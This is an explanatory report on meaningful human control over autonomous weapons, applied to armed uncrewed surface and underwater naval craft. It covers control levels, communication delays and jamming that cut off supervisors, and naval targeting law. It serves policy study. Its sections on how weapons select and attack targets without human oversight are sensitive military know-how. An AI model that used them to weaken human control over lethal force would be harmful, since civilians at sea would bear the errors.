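# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons and its application to uncrewed naval systems

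## Autonomous weapons, human control and uncrewed naval craft

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how much control people must have over a weapon's use of force, when they must exercise it, and who must do so. States have discussed both since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Almost no participant defends weapons under no human control, but participants disagree about what control requires, such as whether a person must approve each attack or whether a commander who sets the targets and area before launch has done enough.

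That disagreement is likely to become practical at sea. A 2015 study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment*, reports that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear there first because open water holds few civilians. The institute's researchers doubted this premise because the waters that navies care about most, such as the Red Sea or those around disputed islands in the South China Sea, are crowded. They also noted that an uncrewed craft may be out of contact with its operators for long periods, a problem land forces seldom face to the same degree. During those periods, the operators cannot approve or stop an attack.

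### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been deleted, but also that the department defines an operator as a person, so the test is still whether the weapon needs a human after activation.

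This functional definition depends on what the weapon does, not on how sophisticated its software is. In 2017, the British Ministry of Defence used a far more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system has to understand a commander's broader intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, objected that this postponed the whole subject indefinitely, and a House of Lords committee called the British definition out of step with usage elsewhere.

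The functional test is broad. A ship's anti-missile gun meets it, as do a munition that searches an area for a target and, arguably, a sea mine. A weapon still counts as autonomous when a supervisor is watching and can override it, because it can attack without that person's input. Governments narrow the category in other ways. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive behind the American definition, applies to guided munitions capable of automated target selection but expressly excludes mines. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a field that still had no agreed meaning for its central term.

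Much confusion about naval craft comes from treating autonomy in navigation and autonomy in attack as the same thing. A vessel may steer itself, avoid collisions and manage its own engines for weeks, and still be unable to fire anything. The standard example is Sea Hunter, a US research programme. Its designers wanted a surface vessel that could trail a quiet diesel-electric submarine for months while obeying the rules of navigation, which requires a great deal of autonomy in movement and none in attack. Conversely, a boat that a sailor steers by remote control would be an autonomous weapon system if its deck gun picked its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2016) used the common term "critical functions" for the two tasks that matter here, selecting and engaging targets.

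### One attack, from detection to impact

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a craft with no one aboard, to guard a strait against enemy attack boats. People have acted on the outcome long before anything happens. Engineers wrote and tested the software, and a commander fixed the patrol area, its duration and the types of target. Someone then activated the system. After that, an attack runs through these steps:

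1. The vessel's radar or camera detects an object.
2. Software tracks the object and compares its shape, heat or sound with stored descriptions of targets.
3. A person or a program selects the object as a target.
4. A person authorises the attack, or the program proceeds without authorisation.
5. The vessel launches a missile or opens fire.
6. The munition travels to the target, perhaps correcting its course with its own sensors.
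7. It hits the target, or something else.

With a human *in the loop*, or operator-in-the-loop control, the sequence stops at step 4 until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, or supervisory control, the sequence continues unless a supervisor monitoring it steps in. The supervisor can do so from the time the selection appears on a screen until launch, or until impact if the munition accepts an order to abort. With a human *out of the loop*, the last human act is activation, and people can influence what follows only through the limits they set beforehand.

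These terms describe how a vessel is controlled at a given moment, and the same vessel can move from one category to another. If a supervised vessel loses its link and continues attacking, its supervisor is out of the loop, even if the vessel is officially classed as supervised. A vessel that must wait for approval cannot lawfully or technically attack without a link, so losing the link prevents the attack but leaves human control intact.

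Officials do not always use these terms so strictly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on US targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026, quotes a contrast between systems in which a human initiates actions and systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, which matches the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop". In the same report, a Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open whether each individual attack counts as one.

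### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the policy debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts, credit Article 36 with using the phrase first, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point to an earlier use in an article by Adams on robotic warfare from 2001–2002.

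The occasion was an apparent conflict between two British government positions. A minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from an uncrewed aircraft that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought such an attack would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law. The two positions were consistent only if "human control" could mean almost anything.

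Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*, and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The organisation added that a human will always set some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient".

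Much of Article 36's definition of control depends on the words "over individual attacks". One attack may include several objects, such as the vehicles in a column. But once a weapon moves on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, people no longer have control in Article 36's sense, however careful the original order was. Others soon dropped the qualifier. UNIDIR warned in 2014 that people were using "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and that these are different requirements.

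A second Article 36 paper, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), went to diplomats that November and showed that a person can be in the loop without meaningful control, for example by pressing a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The paper also discussed sensor-fused shells, which were already in service. A commander chooses an area, and the shell strikes the first object in it whose heat or other features match a stored description. A tractor or a school bus might match as well as an armoured vehicle. Article 36 argued that control over such a weapon depends on how narrowly people describe the target, how small and fixed the area is, and how briefly the weapon works alone. This is in slight tension with the April paper's view that limits set in advance are not enough by themselves, since sufficiently tight limits may leave a commander knowing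 almost everything relevant about the attack.

### Informed launch or power to intervene

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, came at the problem from the other end. They read the advocates' statements, then looked at how armed forces use weapons today and asked what the accepted cases have in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows only what sensors and computers report. A pilot on a planned strike may attack a target that lawyers, staff and commanders chose days earlier. In both cases, they held, humans are in control, and they drew out three components:

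- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that control over its use is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre's list overlaps heavily with Article 36's. Under both, merely pressing a fire button does not count as meaningful control, and both require adequate but not complete information. Article 36 makes accountability a separate requirement, while Horowitz and Scharre treat it mainly as a result, since a commander who knowingly made a decision can be held accountable for it. They also include design, testing and training, which Article 36's 2013 list omits. They leave open whether control must operate at the level of the individual attack, the rules of engagement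 that govern many attacks, or the design of the weapon.

The main disagreement is over control after launch. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics critical of autonomous weapons, proposed minimum standards. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre rejected this, pointing out that nobody can call back a stone from a sling or most projectiles invented since. A standard that almost no weapon in history has met cannot show what is new about autonomy. On their account, a fire-and-forget weapon, which guides itself after launch and cannot be recalled, is under meaningful control if trained operators understand how it will behave and use that understanding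 to decide when to launch it.

This is a persuasive objection to a universal rule, but a weaker defence of every weapon that someone launches with care. A stone is in the air for a few seconds, and the thrower has already picked the target. A craft that searches an area for two days has no target at launch, and the facts its commander relied on can change many times before it finds one. If they do, the permission to attack is out of date. Horowitz and Scharre's argument from practice does not cover such a craft, because their clearest cases involve short flights, known targets or a supervisor who can switch the system off. They list time constraints among the features that make a weapon controllable, but do not say how long is too long.

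Article 36's position moved towards intervention, though less far than ICRAC's. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Article 36 (2016) issued much the same list, but asked for timely human judgement as well as action. Roff and Moyes allow that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that the intervention may come from a human, a process or another system. A device that shuts a weapon down automatically could thus satisfy the clause without any person intervening. Roff and Moyes are stricter than Horowitz and Scharre in requiring a human order and a fresh human legal judgement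 before a weapon goes from one attack to the next.

The later accounts of human control disagree on whether someone must still be able to change a person's well-informed decision to launch. This makes little practical difference for a vessel in constant contact, but for one that spends most of its patrol out of reach, it determines whether the vessel may attack at all.

### What human control is for

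One way to judge the rival accounts is by what people want human control to achieve. In their report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three purposes from the main objections to autonomous weapons, and these are used here to assess each account.

The most immediate purpose of human control is to prevent accidents. A human should keep a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians, or to civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The concern covers mistakes by machine-learning systems as well as broken parts. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which such systems made strange errors that a human operator would easily have caught. They call this human role a "fail-safe mechanism". From here on, this report uses *fail-safe* only in the narrower engineering sense of a design that puts a weapon into a harmless state when control or a critical function is lost.

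Human control should also keep someone accountable. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, investigators can examine the roles of the commander, the supervisor, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon. Each can argue that they played only a limited part or that the system was unpredictable, and criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for wrongful harm. Horowitz and Scharre give a real case that comes close to this, in which the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed their pilots.

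The remaining purpose is to keep the moral decision human. On this view, a person, as a moral agent, has to decide on attacks that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including the lives of enemy combatants. Otherwise those under attack lose any chance of appealing to the humanity they share with the other side. This purpose is the most contestable of the three, because the crew of a ship torpedoed by a distant submarine cannot make that appeal either. Defenders of the principle can reply that an enemy commander still decided to sink the ship, and that this human decision is worth keeping. The principle also has less force when the target is an incoming missile, which carries nobody, than when it is a frigate with a crew.

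A form of control can serve one of these purposes without serving the others, which makes them useful as a test. An automatic shutdown may prevent an accident without any person making a moral judgement. A named officer who approves a machine's choices without examining them can be blamed afterwards, but has neither prevented the error nor really made the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini set aside further concerns that interactions between machines could start or escalate a war, because these are less useful for working out what a controller should do.

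### Five levels of control

There are intermediate arrangements between a human doing everything and a human doing nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini set them out on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, changing mainly the last two levels. They use this scale as the basis of a policy for states.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
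| 1 | Leaves the selection to the human | Selects the target and initiates the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and attacks the target | Supervises, and can override or abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects the target and initiates the attack | Sets the mission's goals at planning or activation, then takes no further part | Out of the loop |

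Moving from level 2 to level 3 increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. The operator no longer has to compare candidates and choose one, but is given a single candidate, and the natural response is to approve it.

A low level on the scale does not guarantee control throughout an attack. An officer who selects a warship and launches a fire-and-forget torpedo at it is at level 1 but cannot stop the torpedo after launch, whereas the supervisor of a level 4 system may be able to abort. The levels also do not reflect how much the human knows or how long they have to think. Approval at level 3 may follow an hour's study or a two-second glance. Level 5 covers an even wider range, from a munition that searches a small box for less than a minute to a mine that waits for months. The scale is best read as describing who selects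 the target and who initiates the attack, with time, information and the possibility of recall treated as separate questions.

### The naval craft

Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are the easiest naval drones to communicate with because radio works above water. UNIDIR reported that by 2015 navies had uses for them in mine clearance, port surveillance, fleet protection and supply, and that the US Office of Naval Research had tested a swarm of 13 as an escort in 2014. An armed USV may carry guns or missiles and return afterwards, or it may be packed with explosives and strike the target itself. In the second case, steering the boat is part of the attack because the boat is the munition.

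Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) range from operator-controlled submersibles on a cable to craft that travel alone. Most of the latter need some autonomy just to navigate, since satellite navigation does not work under water. Their early military work was unarmed, and autonomous underwater vehicles first took part in mine warfare at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003. Human control is harder to maintain on long armed patrols. Contact is difficult at depth, and a navy may not want it anyway, because a silent craft is harder to find and jam. UNIDIR's researchers saw a paradox in this, because the quality that makes such craft most useful also most endangers human control over them.

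A torpedo is a self-propelled underwater munition. Crews steer some types through a trailing wire, while others home in on the target on their own. According to Horowitz and Scharre, commanders in such engagements already rely heavily on computers to find and identify a target and guide the torpedo to it. The attack stays at level 1 if a person chose the target, because the homing is then guidance. If the torpedo instead searches for whatever matches its programming, the machine selects the target.

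Mines wait for the target to come to them. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, with no human deciding which hull. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, a torpedo moored under water, is more selective. It stays dormant until a vessel passes whose signature, the characteristic sound by which sensors recognise a type of ship, matches one in its memory. Nobody updates those signatures after the weapon is in place, and no human is in the loop when it attacks. CAPTOR is an old weapon, but it functions at level 5. UNIDIR wondered whether it had escaped controversy because it stays where its crew put it. If so, the same reassurance would not apply to a UUV that can wait just as long but can also move.

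Shipboard defences may have too little time for a person to approve each shot. The Aegis system detects, tracks and engages aircraft and missiles that match programmed signatures, and close-in guns such as Phalanx fire on whatever gets through. People control these systems by setting the rules, deciding when to activate them and turning them off if conditions change. This is level 4 control, which even many critics of autonomous weapons accept against missiles. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this kind on ships, vehicles or land bases. In its 2023 directive, the US Department of Defense extended the same category to weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. The supervisor of such a weapon is ashore or on another ship, rather than aboard as on a crewed ship, so an order to stop firing has to travel over a communications link.

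## How delay and lost contact limit control at sea

An order to hold fire helps only if it reaches the weapon before the attack becomes irreversible. Whether it arrives in time depends on the link between operator and craft. An operator using a low-orbit satellite can get an answer from a distant vessel in a fraction of a second, while operators may wait twelve hours to reach a submerged vehicle that comes up twice a day.

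### Links above the water

With line-of-sight radio, operators on shore or on another ship talk to the vessel directly. The delay is negligible, but the curve of the Earth limits the range. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Land-to-Ship Maritime Wireless Channels at 5.8 GHz*, give a formula for the limit. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂, and an Earth of radius R, it simplifies to:

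d ≈ √(2Rh₁) + √(2Rh₂)

Sun and colleagues used one antenna 25 m up on the Chinese coast and another 4 m up on a vessel, which gives a line of sight of about 25 km. The signal does not end abruptly at that distance, and they took measurements out to 33 km.

A small drone boat carries its antenna lower, so its radio horizon is closer. Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, tested a radio common on military drones, with both antennas less than 3 m above the water. The formula puts the horizon for that pair at about 11.5 km, so the furthest test point, at 7 miles (11.3 km), was just inside it. Small packets, the size of a command, arrived with negligible loss even beyond 6 miles. Larger packets fared worse as the distance grew, and at 7 miles the connection sometimes failed altogether when the testers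 sent as much data as it would take. Because an order to stop firing takes far less data than the pictures an operator needs to judge a target, operators near the edge of radio range may still be able to give orders after they have lost the information they need to make good decisions.

Saglam and colleagues tested in calm weather. According to the modelling in *Reflections over the Sea* (2026), antennas 2 m high keep a clear path when waves are mostly under 2 m, but rougher seas often block it, and even an antenna 30 m high may not be enough. Directional antennas reach further. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Tactical Wireless Mesh Networks (WMN) Concept for Unmanned Logistics Surface Vehicle (ULSV)* (2019) cites a 2010 US Navy test that reached 58 nautical miles (107 km). By the formula, though, a clear path that long needs a mast more than 200 m tall at each end, so a small boat cannot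 count on that range.

Operators need satellites to communicate with vessels beyond the horizon. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator at the same rate as the Earth rotates, so it stays over one spot. According to the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet, a signal takes 240 to 279 milliseconds to travel up to such a satellite and back down. A message and its reply therefore take about half a second, not counting any delay in the networks on land.

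Low-orbit satellites add little delay because they are only a few hundred kilometres up. Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, measured SpaceX's Starlink network from two ships and found a median round trip to the ground gateway of 18 to 21 milliseconds. A terminal typically carried 16 to 24 megabits per second from ship to shore, which is enough for live video. Most outages lasted about a second or less, although the smaller ship logged 364 of them in 132 hours. A small armed boat in rough water would probably have a worse connection, because cruise ships are stable and nobody was jamming these two. The network itself can also fail. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reports that a global outage in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy drone boats bobbing off California for almost an hour.

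### Links under the water

Salt water absorbs radio waves at the frequencies that ships and satellites use. Very low frequency (VLF) waves, at 3 to 30 kilohertz, travel around the world and penetrate some tens of metres of seawater, so navies use them to broadcast to submarines, but they carry very little data. Gast (2019) explains in *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems* that the waves are 10 to 100 km long, so any practical antenna is far too short for them and can be made efficient only within a narrow band of frequencies. The typical result is 200 bits per second from a transmitter of 500 to 1,000 kilowatts. *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, a 1990s page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a US broadcast of up to four channels at 50 bits per second. The messages went out by priority in a sequence that normally lasted two hours, so waiting in the queue could delay an order far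 more than its travel time did. Submarines cannot reply this way because they have no room for such a transmitter.

Extremely low frequency radio reaches deeper underwater but is even slower. The Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF* gives estimates of the American system's data rate ranging from one bit per second to one bit in nearly three hours. Its signal alerted a deep submarine to come up and use a faster radio.

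Two-way communication under water usually relies on acoustic modems, which send data as sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 m/s, some 200,000 times slower than radio through air. It takes 6.7 seconds to travel 10 km, so a question and its answer take about 13 seconds. The same exchange through a geostationary satellite, thousands of times farther away, takes half a second.

Published figures for the range and speed of these modems differ. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists up to 100 kilobits per second within 1 km, about 10 between 5 and 100 km, and at most 1 beyond that. Elsewhere, it gives only tens to hundreds of *bits* per second for the low frequencies that carry furthest. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum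 range of 20 km. Ten kilobits per second over 10 km is therefore a fairly generous assumption. Modems that use blue-green light reach about 10 megabits per second, but only over about 100 m of clear water.

Operators can work around the limits that water places on communication in several ways, each with a drawback. A cable is fast and hard to jam, but it limits how far the vehicle can go. A surface craft can act as a relay. *Boundary Control Behaviors of Multiple Low-cost AUVs Using Acoustic Communication* (2024) describes a system in which a floating craft communicates with the operators by Wi-Fi and with submerged vehicles through modems with a range of 2 km. Anyone who spots the relay knows roughly where the vehicles are. One vehicle can also collect another's messages and deliver them later. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026)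 reviews such schemes and notes that constant movement between vehicles uses a lot of energy. A vehicle can also surface, raise an antenna and report by satellite. For those few minutes, its link is as good as a surface vessel's, but it is much easier to find.

Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that a submerged vehicle must plan and steer without real-time help from an operator. This conclusion applies only to navigation, since a navy can leave the vehicle unarmed or have it hold fire until an operator responds.

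### Whether an answer can arrive in time

Suppose that software on a vessel has detected a possible target. For a person to affect what happens next, the following must hold:

sensing + message out + human decision + message back < time left before the attack becomes irreversible

Sensing includes the time the software takes to classify the object. The message out brings the operator a picture or a description, and the message back carries the order. The time for each message includes any wait until the vessel and operator are next in contact. The deadline is normally launch, or shortly before impact if the munition can abort after launch.

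A signal takes time to travel, and the link takes time to transmit all the data in a message. The table gives both times for a 100-kilobyte photograph and a 200-bit order to stop. It leaves out delays in networks on land.

| Link | Round trip | Time to send the photograph | Time to send the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio, 11 km, 2.3 Mbit/s | under 0.001 s | 0.35 s | under 0.001 s |
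| Low-orbit satellite, 24 Mbit/s | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | under 0.001 s |
| Geostationary satellite, 1 Mbit/s (assumed) | 0.56 s | 0.8 s | under 0.001 s |
| Acoustic modem, 10 km, 10 kbit/s | 13 s | 80 s | 0.02 s |
| Acoustic modem, 100 km, 1 kbit/s | 133 s | 800 s | 0.2 s |
| VLF broadcast, 200 bit/s | no reply possible | impossible from the craft | 1 s |

Suppose an armed surface vessel detects a fast boat 6 km away, approaching at 40 knots (about 20.6 m/s). The vessel will fire when the boat is 3 km away unless a supervisor stops it, which leaves 146 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify the boat and the supervisor needs 60 to decide, the whole exchange takes about 70 seconds through a low-orbit satellite and 71 or 72 through a geostationary one. Both are fast enough for the supervisor to stop the attack, and the choice of satellite hardly matters because the supervisor's decision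 takes up most of the time.

If a submerged vehicle has the same 146 seconds and a 10 km acoustic link, the order arrives 17 seconds too late. Sensing and deciding still take 70 seconds, the sound's travel time adds 13, and sending the photograph adds another 80, for a total of 163 seconds. The operators could meet the deadline in two ways, but both make the human judgement worse. They could send a line of text instead of the photograph, which cuts the total to about 83 seconds but means the supervisor has to trust the software's description. Or they could keep the photograph and allow the supervisor less than 43 seconds.

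A supervisor may be unable to respond in time even when the link has no delay. A missile flying 5 m above the waves at 300 m/s comes over the horizon of a radar on a 4 m mast about 15 km away and arrives 50 seconds later, too soon for a supervisor who needs a minute to respond. Lost contact can cause much longer delays. If a vehicle surfaces to communicate every six hours, its operators learn of a target three hours after detection on average, and few targets at sea will still be there by then.

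### Slow, thin, jammed and silent links

Delay makes the operator's picture out of date, which may do little harm if the operator knows how old it is and the target is slow. Low bandwidth reduces the quality of even a current picture, and the problem gets worse as a navy adds craft that share the same link. Marine Link reported that during US Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying the data that several boats and flying drones needed at once.

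Jamming is different because the enemy controls it. A jammer floods the receiver with noise, probably when the operators most need the link, and they cannot know how long the jamming will last. The craft may also be unable to tell jamming from an ordinary obstruction. In tests by Saglam and colleagues, a passing cargo ship raised packet loss to nearly 5 per cent.

Onboard software usually detects a lost link by counting the time since the last "heartbeat", a small message that the control station sends at regular intervals. Someone has to decide how long a silence counts as a loss. The smaller of the two cruise ships had about 66 outages a day, and a drone boat with a similar connection would keep raising false alarms if the limit were a fraction of a second. If the limit were one minute, the boat could keep attacking for a minute after its supervisor could no longer stop it. Designers of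 fail-safes must separately decide what the boat should do once the limit has passed.

An enemy may also try to send false orders. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) propose digital signatures, so that a craft obeys only genuine commands, and checks that reveal missing messages. Neither measure can get an order through a jammed channel.

A navy may also deliberately stop communicating with a craft, which creates the paradox UNIDIR identified. Silence hides the craft and protects it from jamming, but it also prevents operators from updating its mission, checking that it is working properly or even locating it. UNIDIR considers these abilities crucial for obeying international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and for holding someone accountable. A navy that values stealth may leave even better modems switched off, so improving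 them will not resolve the paradox.

A submerged vehicle can receive orders without revealing its position, which it risks doing when it sends reports. With a suitable antenna, it could pick up a very low frequency (VLF) radio order to end its mission. Its operators would still not know whether it had received the order or what it had found, so they could not judge any particular attack.

### How permission to attack goes stale

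Permission to attack rests on facts, and at sea the fact that expires soonest is usually where things are. Say that a commander authorises an attack on a ship at a known position, and that the ship can make 15 knots. After six hours, it may have gone 90 nautical miles, or 167 km, in any direction. The area in which it could be is a circle:

π × (167 km)² ≈ 87,000 km²

That is slightly more than the area of Austria. The radius grows in proportion to time, so the area grows with the square of time. It is about 2,400 km² after one hour and close to 350,000 km² after twelve. These are upper limits, because coasts, shipping lanes and a known destination all shrink the circle. The circle does not apply to a craft that follows the ship with its own sensors.

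Delay also makes information about everyone else in the area out of date. A commander who saw empty water around the target at noon knows very little about who will be near it at six. This problem is harder to fix than an outdated target position, because the craft may recognise the ship it was sent to find but have no stored description of the fishing boat beside it.

Other information stored in a craft goes out of date at different rates. A ship's signature changes slowly as parts wear or a shipyard refits it, and UNIDIR warns that navies will find it hard to update the signatures stored in craft that are out of contact. Political facts can hold for months and then change suddenly. UNIDIR notes that the strategy may shift or the war may end during a long patrol. Without satellite navigation, a submerged vehicle may also have to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and Vishwakarma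 and colleagues explain that small errors in this method add up over a long mission. A vehicle instructed to attack only within a certain area could therefore attack outside it.

### Three test cases

The accounts of human control lead to different conclusions depending on the state of the communications link. It therefore helps to keep the craft and target the same while the link gets worse, and then to consider a case with no link.

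In case A, a navy posts an armed surface drone in a strait that ferries, merchant ships and fishing boats also use. The drone carries missiles, like the Comet drone boat described in Army Recognition's *BlackSea Technologies unveils Comet USV with Hellfire and Sidewinder missiles* (2026). The navy's operators ashore have a working low-orbit satellite link to the drone. Its software classifies an approaching fast boat as an enemy attack boat 146 seconds before the drone's last chance to fire. On the figures above, an operator has time to look at the picture, think for a minute and answer, with more than a minute to spare.

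In Case B, the same drone is in the same strait with the same boat approaching, but an enemy starts jamming the link before the operators have answered. The drone's sensors and missiles still work, but nobody ashore can see what it sees or send it orders. The last human instruction is only a few minutes old, so the permission has had little time to become outdated, and the difficulty is almost entirely that the operators cannot answer.

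In case C, an armed underwater vehicle is five days into a ten-day patrol and has neither sent nor received a message since launch. Its orders are to torpedo a certain class of enemy warship within a set area, and a ship whose sound matches the stored signature is now approaching. Endurance would not prevent such a patrol, since unarmed underwater gliders already stay out for weeks or months. In five days, a ship moving at 15 knots could have travelled more than 3,300 km, so the ship positions the commander knew at launch are no longer useful. If the war ended yesterday, the vehicle's operators know but have no way to send it that information.

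Researchers disagree about whether people can control craft like the one in case C. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that nobody can supervise each decision without a reliable link, and that deciding when and how to use a system is not meaningful control. They conclude that fully autonomous weapons are unwarranted if meaningful control is the only way to avoid a responsibility gap. Brutzman and colleagues, in work funded by the missile maker Raytheon, argue that people can keep control over long distances and times, even when an enemy disrupts communication, if they write precise orders and test them beforehand. But for the most dangerous waters, where an enemy may be using deception, their scheme has a human confirm what the target is and authorise lethal force, and no one can do either in case C.

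## The legal judgements a naval attack requires

The operator in case A has about a minute to judge whether the drone may lawfully fire. In case C, the commander makes all the human judgements at least five days before the warship comes into range. How much that difference matters depends on what people have to judge and how much of it they can settle in advance.

In *Waging warfare at sea*, Zeith (2026), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the law of naval warfare as a patchwork of treaties and custom, much of it about a century old. The main modern treaty on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Its targeting rules apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians on land or strikes targets there. Lawyers widely accept that similar customary rules govern attacks on ships, but they disagree about how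 strictly.

Navies therefore rely on manuals by legal and naval experts, which are not legally binding. The best known is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), which experts are now updating. A newer one is *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, which the US Naval War College published in 2025, two years after the first. It is meant to state only existing law. An article in Defense One (2023) criticised the San Remo Manual for going beyond state practice and for being written, in the 1990s, without uncrewed warships in mind.

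### Five judgements

The rules require an attacker to answer five questions. Sensors and stored lists can help answer each one, but a full answer also depends on what people are doing and why.

| Question | What sensors or lists can help settle | What depends on conduct and context |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vessel a lawful target? | The class of a warship, from its sound or radar profile | Whose warship it is, and whether it has surrendered |
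| Has a merchant or neutral ship lost its protection? | The type of ship, and whether warships are escorting it | What it carries, for whom, and whether it is resisting a search |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Other vessels within the weapon's destructive radius | Who is aboard, and what the attack is worth at that moment |
| What precautions are feasible? | Which sensors and weapons are available | How much time there is, and what another look would cost |
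| Should the attack stop? | A target that no longer matches its description | Surrender, new arrivals or the end of the war |

The first question is easier at sea than on land because naval targeting is based on the ship. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges*, explains that a commander on land has to ask whether a person is a combatant or a civilian taking part in the fighting, while at sea the crew share the ship's status. An enemy warship is a lawful target whether it is attacking or sailing home, unless it has surrendered. Most of the first question is therefore resolved if software can reliably recognise an enemy class.

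It is much harder to judge whether a merchant ship may be attacked. The term covers any ship in commercial or private service, from tankers to ferries, and these ships are normally immune from attack. According to Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, an enemy merchant ship can lose that immunity by carrying troops, gathering intelligence, sailing in a convoy under enemy escort, carrying weapons that endanger warships, or otherwise contributing effectively to the enemy's military operations. Troops below deck can't be seen from a distance, as an escort can, and the last category is very broad.

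Navies traditionally establish a ship's status by stopping and searching it. A navy may do this to a neutral ship that it reasonably suspects of carrying contraband or breaking a blockade, but suspicion alone does not make the ship a target. Zeith describes an older practice that escalated in stages, from warning shots to a shot across the bow, and allowed sinking only if the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Stephens and Zeith want to restore parts of this older law on the use of force. An uncrewed boat can broadcast the warnings, as Schmitt and Goddard point out, but somebody still has to judge whether the other crew heard, understood and refused. In the meantime, they hold, a ship whose status is in doubt must be treated as civilian.

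The fast boat in case A raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its shape may match that of an enemy attack boat, but smugglers and fishing crews use fast boats too. Its course, its reaction to a warning and any weapons on deck are better evidence than its shape, so the operator should spend the minute examining them.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Schmitt and Goddard see no special problem where a human approves or supervises the attack, since that person can weigh the harm against the advantage. They accept that an autonomous craft may be unable to do this, and suggest programming it to hold fire whenever a vessel that does not match the target description is within the weapon's destructive radius.

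That precaution protects bystanders near the target but not civilians aboard it. McLaughlin gives the example of the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with 24 civilian mariners and 27 military personnel. It is an auxiliary, a support vessel under a navy's control that an enemy may attack as it would a warship. McLaughlin argues that the civilian crew are liable to attack along with the ship and do not count as collateral damage. Others would count them but expect the military advantage to outweigh the harm in most cases. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the new edition clarifies that proportionality works differently at sea and on land. Developers of a program for weighing harm would have to build one side of this dispute into it.

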